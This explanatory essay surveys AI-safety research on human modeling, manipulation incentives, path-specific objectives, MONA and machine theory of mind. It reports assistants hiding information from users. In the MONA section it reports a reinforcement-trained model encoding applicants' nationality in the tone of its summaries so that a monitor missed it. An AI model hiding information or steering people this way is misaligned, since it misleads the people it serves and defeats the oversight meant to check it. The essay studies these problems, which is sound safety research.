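### Helpful assistants that hide things

Earlier analyses of assistance games assumed that the person and the assistant can both see everything relevant. Emmons and colleagues studied games in which each sees only part of the world. They proved that an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly can still have reasons to interfere with what the person observes. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the other can be generated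 from it, for example by deleting part of it or adding noise. The researchers identified three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

The first is to communicate something that only the assistant knows. Suppose an assistant detects ice on a track but can reach the train operator only through a dashboard. The two might agree that a blank speed gauge means ice. The operator then loses the speed reading but learns about the ice, which is more important. Emmons and colleagues proved that individual acts of this kind can be necessary even when the person plays as well as possible. But they also proved that there is always a best solution without interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy, its rule for what to do in every situation. The policy in this example tells the operator about ice, which a gauge that always showed the speed would not do.

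An assistant might also hide something to find out what a person wants. If a manager can see that one of two trains has a fault, she will choose the other, and the assistant learns nothing about which she normally prefers. The assistant might hide the fault report on a day when the choice hardly matters, then use what it learns to serve her better later. It can have this incentive when people choose whatever has the best immediate result, but not if the manager acts optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

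The third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues used a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is its value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose route A is always faster than route B, by one minute on half of days and by seven minutes on the rest. A traveler with β = 1 who knows only the average difference of four minutes will choose the slower route 1.8% of the time. If the assistant reveals each day's difference, the traveler will choose the slower route 13.5% of the time, mostly on days when the gap is one minute. Hiding the daily figures cuts the time lost to mistakes from about 0.14 to 0.07 minutes per trip.

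An assistant needs a model of the traveler's mistakes to see this advantage. Without one, a behaviorist genie would have no reason to hide the figures, though it could still follow an agreed signal such as the blank gauge. An overseer who saw an assistant hiding the figures would have to work out whether it was helping the traveler or steering them. Garrabrant thought overseers could not make this kind of distinction.

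Emmons and colleagues also studied the trade-off in an experimental model. Interference let the assistant pass on private information but destroyed other useful information, and the assistant had more incentive to interfere when it had more private information.

They avoid calling this interference deception, because it makes a person who knows the assistant's policy less certain about the world but still able to form accurate probabilities. But someone using a trained neural network is unlikely to know its policy in such detail, and may take what they see at face value. The train operator might then think the blank gauge is broken and keep driving toward the ice.

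## The case for keeping the model and removing the incentive

An assistant that hides travel figures from a traveler does so because it scores better on its objective when the traveler sees less. One line of research, much of it from DeepMind, would let an AI keep its knowledge of people but change its objective so that it gains nothing by influencing them. On this view, what an AI knows about people matters less than whether its objective rewards changing them. Overseers would have to examine the objective, which developers choose, rather than find every thought about people inside a neural network, as Garrabrant's ban requires.

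### Incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which every arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw one kind of node for the AI's decisions, another for the quantities it tries to maximize, and a third for everything else. For a news recommender that earns a point per click, the diagram has two routes:

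posts shown → reader's opinions → clicks → reward

posts shown → clicks → reward

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to get reward. In symbols, there is such an incentive on X if, for every best policy,

E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the reward and U_X(d) is the reward if X alone responded to some decision d while everything else stayed the same. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to the reward through X. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the reader's opinions. If emotional readers click more predictably, for example, the recommender could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

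The diagram needs no numbers, so it shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. It also doesn't depend on how much the AI knows about psychology. A recommender can have an incentive to change its readers even if it has only behavior rules, and can lack that incentive even if it has a detailed model of them.

Designers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, so Everitt and colleagues proposed stopping changes in opinion from affecting the recommender's reward. Their remedy adds a human model to the system. This separate, fixed model of the reader's original preferences would predict clicks, and the reward would depend on those predictions. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the reader's mind, but would still have a reason to find posts the reader likes.

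### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs someone ought to have, and may think it wrong to try. The method removes the AI's incentive to control those beliefs in any direction, so designers don't have to decide which are right.

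It works in four steps:

1. The designers mark some variables as delicate.
2. They choose a default action, such as showing a random article.
3. They estimate how the delicate variables would develop after the default action.
4. They score each possible action as if the delicate variables had followed that baseline course, while everything else responds to the action as usual.

An ordinary objective and a path-specific one differ in a single term:

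ordinary score of a = E[U(a, Z(a))]

path-specific score of a = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the action, ā is the default action, U is the total reward, and Z(a) and Z(ā) are the courses the delicate variables take after a and ā.

Suppose a recommender shows a reader one article today and one tomorrow, each either calm or angry in tone. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a calm reader clicks on a calm article 50% of the time and an angry one 40% of the time. An angry reader clicks on a calm article 20% of the time and an angry one 90% of the time. The reader starts out calm. A calm article today, which is the default, leaves the reader calm tomorrow, while an angry article makes the reader angry. Tomorrow the recommender will show whichever article suits the reader's mood.

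| Article today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow, actual mood | Ordinary score | Clicks tomorrow, baseline mood | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Angry | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ordinary recommender shows the angry article, giving up 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.4 tomorrow. The path-specific objective doesn't count tomorrow's gain, so a recommender using it shows the calm article.

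The recommender still takes the reader's mood into account. If a reader arrives angry for reasons unrelated to the recommender and the baseline holds that mood fixed, the angry article scores 1.8 and the calm one 1.1. The recommender will show the angry article, because it is rewarded no more for calming readers than for angering them.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the same behavior with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person blocks the short path unless the agent barges them into the river. The ordinary agent barges the person into the river and collects 10 points, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. When the researchers made one in ten moves random, the path-specific agent sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path.

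### What the baseline requires

Someone has to work out what the reader's opinions would have been, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is to simulate the reader's response to a default policy that the designers trust. A cruder way is to apply a rule for how opinions usually drift, and the crudest is to assume they stay as they are now. That assumption requires only a record of what the reader currently thinks, though even beliefs are hard to observe. To run the simulation, designers need a causal model of how people change their minds.

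Designers generally can't get that model from experiments on real readers. Over more than one time step, the calculation requires the same variable to respond to an action along one path but not along another, and no experiment can make that happen. Designers must add assumptions or work in a simulated world. They also have to decide how to divide a person's mind into variables and which of them are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

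The method may therefore require more human modeling than an ordinary objective, and far more than a behaviorist genie allows. Designers could use the model in training and leave it out of the finished AI, but the rewards computed from it would contain information about people, some of which the AI could learn.

The method also needs a route to the reward that avoids the delicate variables. Suppose the transit AI is rewarded when the city's engineers approve a design, and their approval depends on what they believe about it. If the developers mark those beliefs as delicate and hold them at a baseline, a good design scores no better than a bad one and the AI learns nothing. The AI would need another measure of success, such as simulated travel times. Path-specific objectives therefore don't fix the kind of audit that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

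### Influence without an incentive

An AI with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part of the world to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already cope with influence from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove.

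In their simulated news recommender, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A real recommender could do worse if the posts that best fit a reader's present views also happened to radicalize the reader, even though each choice would be correct under the path-specific objective.

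One response would be to reward the AI for keeping people's preferences as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that this differs from removing the incentive to change preferences and is often worse, since people also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence. An AI rewarded this way would have a reason to keep such arguments from them.

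*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose designers remove a recommender's incentive to change readers' opinions but reward it for hours spent reading. If angry readers read for longer, the recommender may make the same choices as one designed to make readers angry.

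### Looking one step ahead

Another way to remove long-term incentives is to stop the objective at the present step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of this for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its actions. Shah was the senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to high total reward, including reward many steps later. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", picks the action that maximizes

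r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh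 one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this. But the encoding reappeared when the approval score came from running a frozen copy of the decision maker and checking the result, because approval then depended on outcomes again.

Under MONA, the AI still has an incentive within a single step to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA also does not prevent sycophancy, in which an AI tells users what they want to hear, and it gives up strategies whose value overseers can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Approval of individual steps is also close to the process-level feedback that Garrabrant worried about.

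### When the diagram misses an incentive

A trained system can have an incentive to influence people even when its diagram shows none. *Discovering Agents* (2022) finds this problem in the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. Developers commonly train the click predictor on readers' past behavior, which includes clicks made after earlier posts had changed their opinions. If readers were easier to sway, this data would differ, so the predictions would too, and the recommender would adapt its choices. It would then be influencing readers in a goal-directed way, although the diagram contains no path to the reward through their changed opinions.

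Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wanted the predictor to estimate what a reader would click on before changing their mind, perhaps by learning how each post would do if offered on its own. But the same diagram fits both predictors, so *Discovering Agents* concludes that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". The analysis is trustworthy only if the rules governing the variables outside the AI's control do not depend on one another. Here the rule for predicting clicks depends on the rule for how readers change their minds.

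Christiano raised a related objection in 2019. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward from each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's objective is accuracy. But the two parts together steer the world toward high reward, so anyone drawing the diagram must first identify the agents correctly.

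Changes to training can also bring back an incentive that a short-sighted objective had hidden. Krueger and colleagues studied a method that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Even if each learner responds only to its immediate reward, this selection favors learners whose earlier actions made later tasks easier. In some tests, it produced the long-term influence that the short-sighted objective was supposed to prevent.

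### Scientist AI

Goals can also enter an AI through the text it learns from. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained to imitate people may take on human goals such as self-preservation. They propose "Scientist AI", which is meant to learn about those goals without adopting them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

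The design separates what people say from what is true. If an official writes that a new line will double ridership, the training data records that the official made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether ridership will double. The training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning it depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so the effects of a released prediction never feed back into the training.

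Such a Predictor may model people in great detail. Bengio and colleagues expect it to predict other agents' plans and deceptions, and the effects of its own answers. If a user asked whether a transport committee would approve a plan after reading a certain report, the Predictor would give a probability, and its training would never have rewarded it for bringing about either result. Any planning would happen in separate code that people can inspect. Before releasing an output, that code would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the output was to cause harm, and would withhold it if the risk was too high.

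Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Harmful outputs would pass the check only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among the networks training starts from and that training does not reward them. For example, if a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, its probability would be one in 10²⁰. But a single flaw that caused all 20 errors would make the disaster far more likely, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare.

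The proof does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the goals of a larger system built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state what the labeling of claims must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a safe system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

Even if the design removes the AI's incentive to influence people, a detailed enough prediction could still involve mind crime or a model of a hostile superintelligence.

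## Whether predicting behavior already means modeling minds

A behaviorist genie that plans a transit system has to predict what passengers will do. If predicting people well always requires a model of their beliefs and desires, Yudkowsky's restriction would leave the genie unable to plan anything that depends on people. But if rules about behavior are enough, the restriction only makes planning harder and somewhat less accurate. Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about whether prediction requires modeling minds long before anyone proposed such an AI.

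### Psychology without mental terms

John B. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, set psychology the goal of predicting and controlling behavior. He thought psychologists could do this without using words such as "consciousness", "mind" or "mental states". In a finished science, they could predict the response from the stimulus and work out the stimulus from the response. Watson had tried the method on birds in the Tortugas. He recorded what they did, reared the young to separate habit from heredity, and found that he could partly control the birds' reactions by using nests and eggs as stimuli. He would have studied people the same way, but he expected that working out the psychology of an educated European would take several lifetimes.

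Skinner extended behaviorism to language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in a review two years later. On Skinner's account, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to a subtle property of it. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could name a property to match each remark only after hearing it, so his account could not predict what the person would say.

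This objection is weaker against a rule about late trains, because designers can define the stimulus (a ten-minute delay) and the response (leaving the platform) in advance and count both. Behavior rules therefore look most promising for crowds and routines, and least promising for conversation.

Gilbert Ryle gave behaviorism a philosophical form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that calling glass brittle means saying that it breaks easily, not naming something inside it that causes the breaking. He thought mental words likewise describe what a person would do in various circumstances. Despite the shared name, this view is awkward for a behaviorist genie. If a mind is only a pattern of behavior, a genie with a complete set of rules for a person's behavior would also have a complete description of that person's mind.

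Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) presents the standard objections to behaviorism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what someone does about a desire depends on their other beliefs and desires, so no single rule connects the desire to the action. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if they know what it is and don't think taking it conflicts with something they want more, such as owing nobody a favor. This suggests that the genie's rules will need a great many exceptions. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. His example supports the idea of a behaviorist genie because it separates minds from behavior.

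### A machine that only looks things up

Block thought these objections left one behaviorist claim unrefuted, that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it must be intelligent. He designed an imaginary machine as a counterexample to it.

In Ned Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which at least one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine how one particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credited the intelligence it shows to its programmers.

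The machine's table contains a reply to anything someone might say to Aunt Bertha, but no entry represents what she believes or wants. It is therefore possible in principle to predict behavior without representing mental states. The table is still a human model in the broad sense, because it represents what a person will do. The programmers also had to think about Aunt Bertha's mind to build the table, but they did this before the conversation began.

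The machine's size is the obvious difficulty. Block considered an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also suggested ways to shrink it, such as an 850-word vocabulary or a branching tree in place of separate conversations, but he conceded that these only postpone the explosion.

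The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed repairing behaviorism by defining intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this gives up behaviorism, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. Either way, engineers have to meet Dennett's condition, since a genie must fit on a real computer. They would need to replace the table with something far smaller, and a model of people's beliefs and desires is the obvious candidate.

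### Beliefs and desires as a way to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed. People use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has encountered, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

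In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs. Gardner learns by phone that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Martians with perfect physics could predict this too, but they would have to calculate every braking maneuver along the route. Dennett thinks they would also miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could order the same shares with countless different finger and vocal cord movements, and only the intentional stance shows why the market would respond the same way to all of them.

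Dennett concludes that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts. A decade earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had argued that whether something is an intentional system depends on the strategy of whoever is trying to predict it. By 1981 he stressed that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. A lectern doesn't qualify as a believer because, although the theory that it wants to stay where it is predicts its behavior perfectly, people could already predict that behavior without the theory.

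Suppose a train's platform changes from 2 to 5 while the loudspeakers in the main hall are broken, and the genie sends staff to platform 2 to redirect people. If it handles a wide variety of such mix-ups equally well, the easiest way to predict what it does may be to suppose that it keeps track of what passengers believe. If so, by Dennett's standard it does keep track of their beliefs, even if its programmers wrote only rules about loudspeakers and platforms. For Block, whether it does would depend on how the program works.

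The two views are closer in practice than this suggests. Dennett argues that a system with many ways to sense and act needs complex internal structure. A simple thermostat's internal states could also control a water tank, but a thermostat that recognized shivering people and bought its own fuel would have states suited to almost no other job. He would therefore expect a genie with broad skill at predicting people to have rich internal structure. Since Arbital defines a behaviorist genie by what it models and not by how well it predicts, the genie's overseers would have to examine that structure to tell whether it qualifies.

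### Apes, infants and a hidden marble

Psychologists who study animals and infants usually can't see what is happening inside their subjects' heads, and the subjects can't explain it. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that one. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the person wanted, but she might just have learned which objects go with which situations.

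Later researchers turned to false beliefs, because a subject who predicts that someone will act on a false belief can't simply be going by the facts. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the subject has to predict where she will look for it.

A mind reader could reason that Sally saw the marble go into the basket, did not see Anne move it, and so believes it is still there. She wants the marble, so she will look in the basket. A subject with only behavior rules could make the same prediction from the fact that Sally put the marble in the basket and the rule that people look for things where they put them.

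Changing the story can defeat that rule, but a better rule is always available:

| Change to the story | Prediction from Sally's beliefs | Rule that gives the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Basket | People look where they put a thing |
| Sally watches the move through a window | Box | People look where a thing was when they last faced it with a clear view |
| Sally sees nothing, but a friend phones to tell her | Box | As above, unless someone has since named another place |
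| The friend's reports are usually false | Basket | As above, but reports from people who are usually wrong don't count |

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman used this kind of argument in 2005. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon had just reported that 15-month-old infants look longer when a person reaches for a toy somewhere other than where she believes it is. Perner and Ruffman replied that the infants might know only that people look for objects where they last saw them.

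Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had made the point more generally in 2003, writing about chimpanzees. To work out what Sally believes, a mind reader first has to observe something, such as which way she was facing when the marble moved. Another subject could use the same observation to predict what Sally will do next without working out what she believes. A subject with enough behavior rules can therefore pass any test of this kind that a mind reader can pass.

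Povinelli and Vonk favored a test meant to rule out learned rules about behavior. A chimpanzee wears two visors of different colors, one see-through and one opaque, and then meets people wearing them. It has never watched anyone behave in either visor, so it has no rule about them and must draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related test on apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that it was see-through, and others that it was opaque. Only the apes that had found it opaque tended to expect a person behind it to act on a false belief. A determined skeptic can still propose a behavioral rule, such as that others lose track of things in situations where the ape itself did.

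These arguments show that success on a test does not prove mind reading, but in the 1990s the psychologist Andrew Whiten gave a reason to doubt that behavior rules explain that success equally well. Suppose passengers can find out in ten ways that a train is canceled, and might respond in any of ten ways. Separate rules connecting each way of finding out to each response require 10 × 10 = 100 links. Connecting them all through a single variable requires only 10 + 10 = 20. If the city adds an eleventh way to announce cancellations, a system with separate rules has to learn ten new links, while a system with the single variable has to learn one.

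That variable functions as a belief. Forming one is useful for a learning system with limited data and memory, so a genie's builders could start with behavior rules and end up with a genie that contains something like beliefs.

### Tests and probes of AI systems

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict artificial agents by watching them move around a simple grid. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the agents collect colored squares, and ToMnet turns their past paths into vectors, or lists of numbers, for an agent's character and mental state. ToMnet uses these vectors to predict the agent's next action in a new scene. It passed a grid version of the Sally–Anne test after learning from behavior alone. But its designers had given it separate places for character and mental state, so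 its success is weak evidence that a network would form such variables without being designed to. A successor, ToMnet+, also inferred social ties between agents and predicted their intended destinations with over 80% accuracy.

Researchers have since given language models written versions of the same tests. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to Kosinski's stories could make a model fail. In one of the original stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

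Kosinski published a stricter test with 40 tasks in 2024. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly for all eight versions of its story, including those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 also matched people on a large collection of false-belief tasks and did better than people on irony and other non-literal language. But the tasks came from earlier publications that were probably in GPT-4's training data, and large models sometimes failed reworded versions of a harder test about what one character thinks another believes. A model that had memorized the answers would be a small, real example of Block's machine. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its mistakes are poor evidence about the far stronger systems of 2026.

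Researchers can inspect a neural network's internal activity completely, unlike a chimpanzee's. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from that activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes on two language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to read both what a story's main character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. Altering these representations greatly changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, so the models were apparently using them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar representations in models that process video as well as text, with a linear boundary separating true beliefs from false ones.

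A probe for false belief may be detecting something else. If the character in every story has a false belief exactly when she was out of the room, "she was out of the room" would fit the probe's training labels just as well. Povinelli and Vonk's objection about chimpanzees therefore applies inside a network too. Researchers can start to separate the two using, for instance, stories in which a character was in the room but asleep, or was away but heard the news.

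Language models also represent facts about the person using them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2 to read its internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class. When they changed the estimate, the model's answers changed. Nobody had designed the model to track these traits. They are not beliefs, but knowing them would help someone tailor an argument to a reader.

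### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to new cover stories and some new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues presented it as a model of human cognition.

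What Centaur models was still disputed after *Nature* published it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads toward a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters mostly compare its outputs with people's. Block's argument applies to Centaur here, because comparing outputs alone could give the same score to a system that thinks and one that does not.

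The failure these critics describe would strengthen the case for a behaviorist genie. If Centaur predicts people across 160 experiments with no model of cognition, then behavior rules can do much more than Chomsky's objection suggests. But matching people's choices can't show whether Centaur has a model of their minds. Centaur started as a language model trained on human text, and probes have found representations of belief in other models of that kind. Its success therefore shows how well a learned system can predict people, but not that it does so with behavior rules.

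### What a general agent has to learn

Experiments on particular networks leave open whether some other design could avoid modeling people. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about every agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean an approximation of

P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

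They assume a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can choose between at least two actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ measures how far it falls short. Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1, someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can recover each probability P with an error no greater than

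√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a station gate opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent may aim for it to open either at most k times in ten attempts or more than k times. With k = 6, the second goal succeeds 65% of the time, so a good agent picks it. With k = 7, the first goal succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent switches. An observer can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the gate's probability of opening is about 0.7, even if nobody gave the agent a model of gates.

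For an agent with δ = 10%, the formula gives these limits on the error, in percentage points:

| Longest goal (n) | Event with 50% probability | Event with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| 51 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 501 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Agents that can achieve longer goals must have more accurate models. But these models can still miss rare events. An agent that handles 51-step goals might treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent with only immediate goals needs no world model, because even its best possible choices are consistent with any probabilities of what happens next. This exception is little help with a transit system, where most steps matter because of what they make possible later.

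An experiment tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent always failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem does not directly cover minds, because it assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, and beliefs can't be observed. Richens and colleagues say that it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of the world would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims, as its title indicates, that the result still holds in that case. The theorem also assumes that probabilities stay fixed and that the agent can always get back to an earlier state, and both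 assumptions fit people badly. Passengers trust announcements less after a false one, and no action will return them to the state they were in before they heard a piece of news.

Even if the theorem did apply to people, it would not settle the dispute over behavior rules. If the states record only what people can be seen to do, a model of how one state follows another is what Watson wanted, a way to predict the response from the stimulus. But suppose the marble is in the box and Sally is at the door. Where she looks for it depends on whether she saw it move, which the present appearance of the room doesn't show. To predict her, the state has to include either the relevant history (where she was when the marble moved) or a summary of it (what she believes). The theorem would hold for either description.

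It also does not apply to an agent that is bad at goals involving people, and an AI that only designs alloys can be bad at those goals and still do its job. But an AI that can carry out long plans that depend on a transport committee's decisions must be able to predict those decisions.

### Three grades of model

Models of people come in three grades, which differ in what they represent:

- Behavior rules link a situation directly to an action. Block's table is the extreme case.
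- Compressed mental variables stand between the situation and the action. They represent what a person believes, wants or tends to do, as ToMnet's vectors do.
- A detailed simulation computes the processes that produce the behavior. Block imagined machines that simulate a person's particles, neurons or psychological mechanisms.

A mental variable is not just a rough simulation of an agent's internal workings. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes ToMnet's designers as saying that a theory of mind "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure". People predict their friends without estimating what their friends' neurons are doing. The grades also don't measure accuracy, since Block's table, which is impossible to build, could predict Aunt Bertha as well as a simulation of her brain could.

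The five aims that Arbital lists for a behaviorist genie call for different exclusions:

| Aim | What the genie has to do without |
|---|---|
| Avoid mind crime when modeling people | Detailed simulations |
| Avoid modeling distant superintelligences | Detailed simulations and mental variables of them |
| Avoid manipulating its programmers | Detailed simulations and mental variables of them, and some behavior rules |
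| Avoid mind crime in internal processes | Subprograms that are themselves minds, whatever they model |
| Make self-improvement less accessible | Detailed models of how it and other AIs work |

It is implausible that a number representing how likely Sally is to look in the basket could be a victim of mind crime, but a simulation of her brain might be. A genie could therefore keep behavior rules, and probably mental variables too, without committing mind crime in its models of people.

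Limits on modeling minds have to be stricter for distant superintelligences, because an AI might need only a rough idea of a hostile agent's goals to work out what that agent would demand. Rules for predicting behavior from past observations hardly matter here, since nobody has observed how such a being behaves.

Preventing manipulation is the hardest aim to match to a grade, because it requires removing variables that represent the programmers' mental states and also some rules about behavior, such as the one about engineers and long appendixes.

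To improve itself, an AI needs to know how its own machinery works, which mental variables don't describe. An AI that represented itself only as wanting to finish a timetable by noon would learn nothing from this about how to build a better planner.

A genie could in principle have mental variables for passengers and none for its programmers. It could then make useful predictions in a station, such as who will miss an announcement, without being able to predict which argument will persuade the engineer who audits it. The obstacle is that mental variables are attractive because the same one can apply to many people. A network that learned a variable for "has not heard the news" from commuters could also apply it to an engineer who has not yet noticed a flaw.

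## Manipulation by systems that hold no model of people

Even if engineers managed to build a genie with no model of anyone's mind, it might still manipulate people. It could not work out which argument would sway an auditor or which news would upset a commuter, but an optimizer can discover what works on people by trying things and counting the results.

### Two headlines

In an illustration with invented numbers, a program has to choose between two headlines for a transit news page. Readers click on headline A 10% of the time, and seeing it does not change their mood. Calm readers click on headline B 5% of the time, and agitated readers click on it 30% of the time. Each showing of B has a 20% chance of agitating a calm reader, who then stays agitated. The program shows A 50 times to one reader and B 50 times to another, both calm at the start, and keeps the headline that gets more clicks.

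Headline A earns 50 × 0.1 = 5 clicks on average. For B, the chance that the reader is still calm just before showing number t is 0.8ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected number of clicks over n showings is

0.3n − 1.25(1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which comes to about 13.75 when n is 50.

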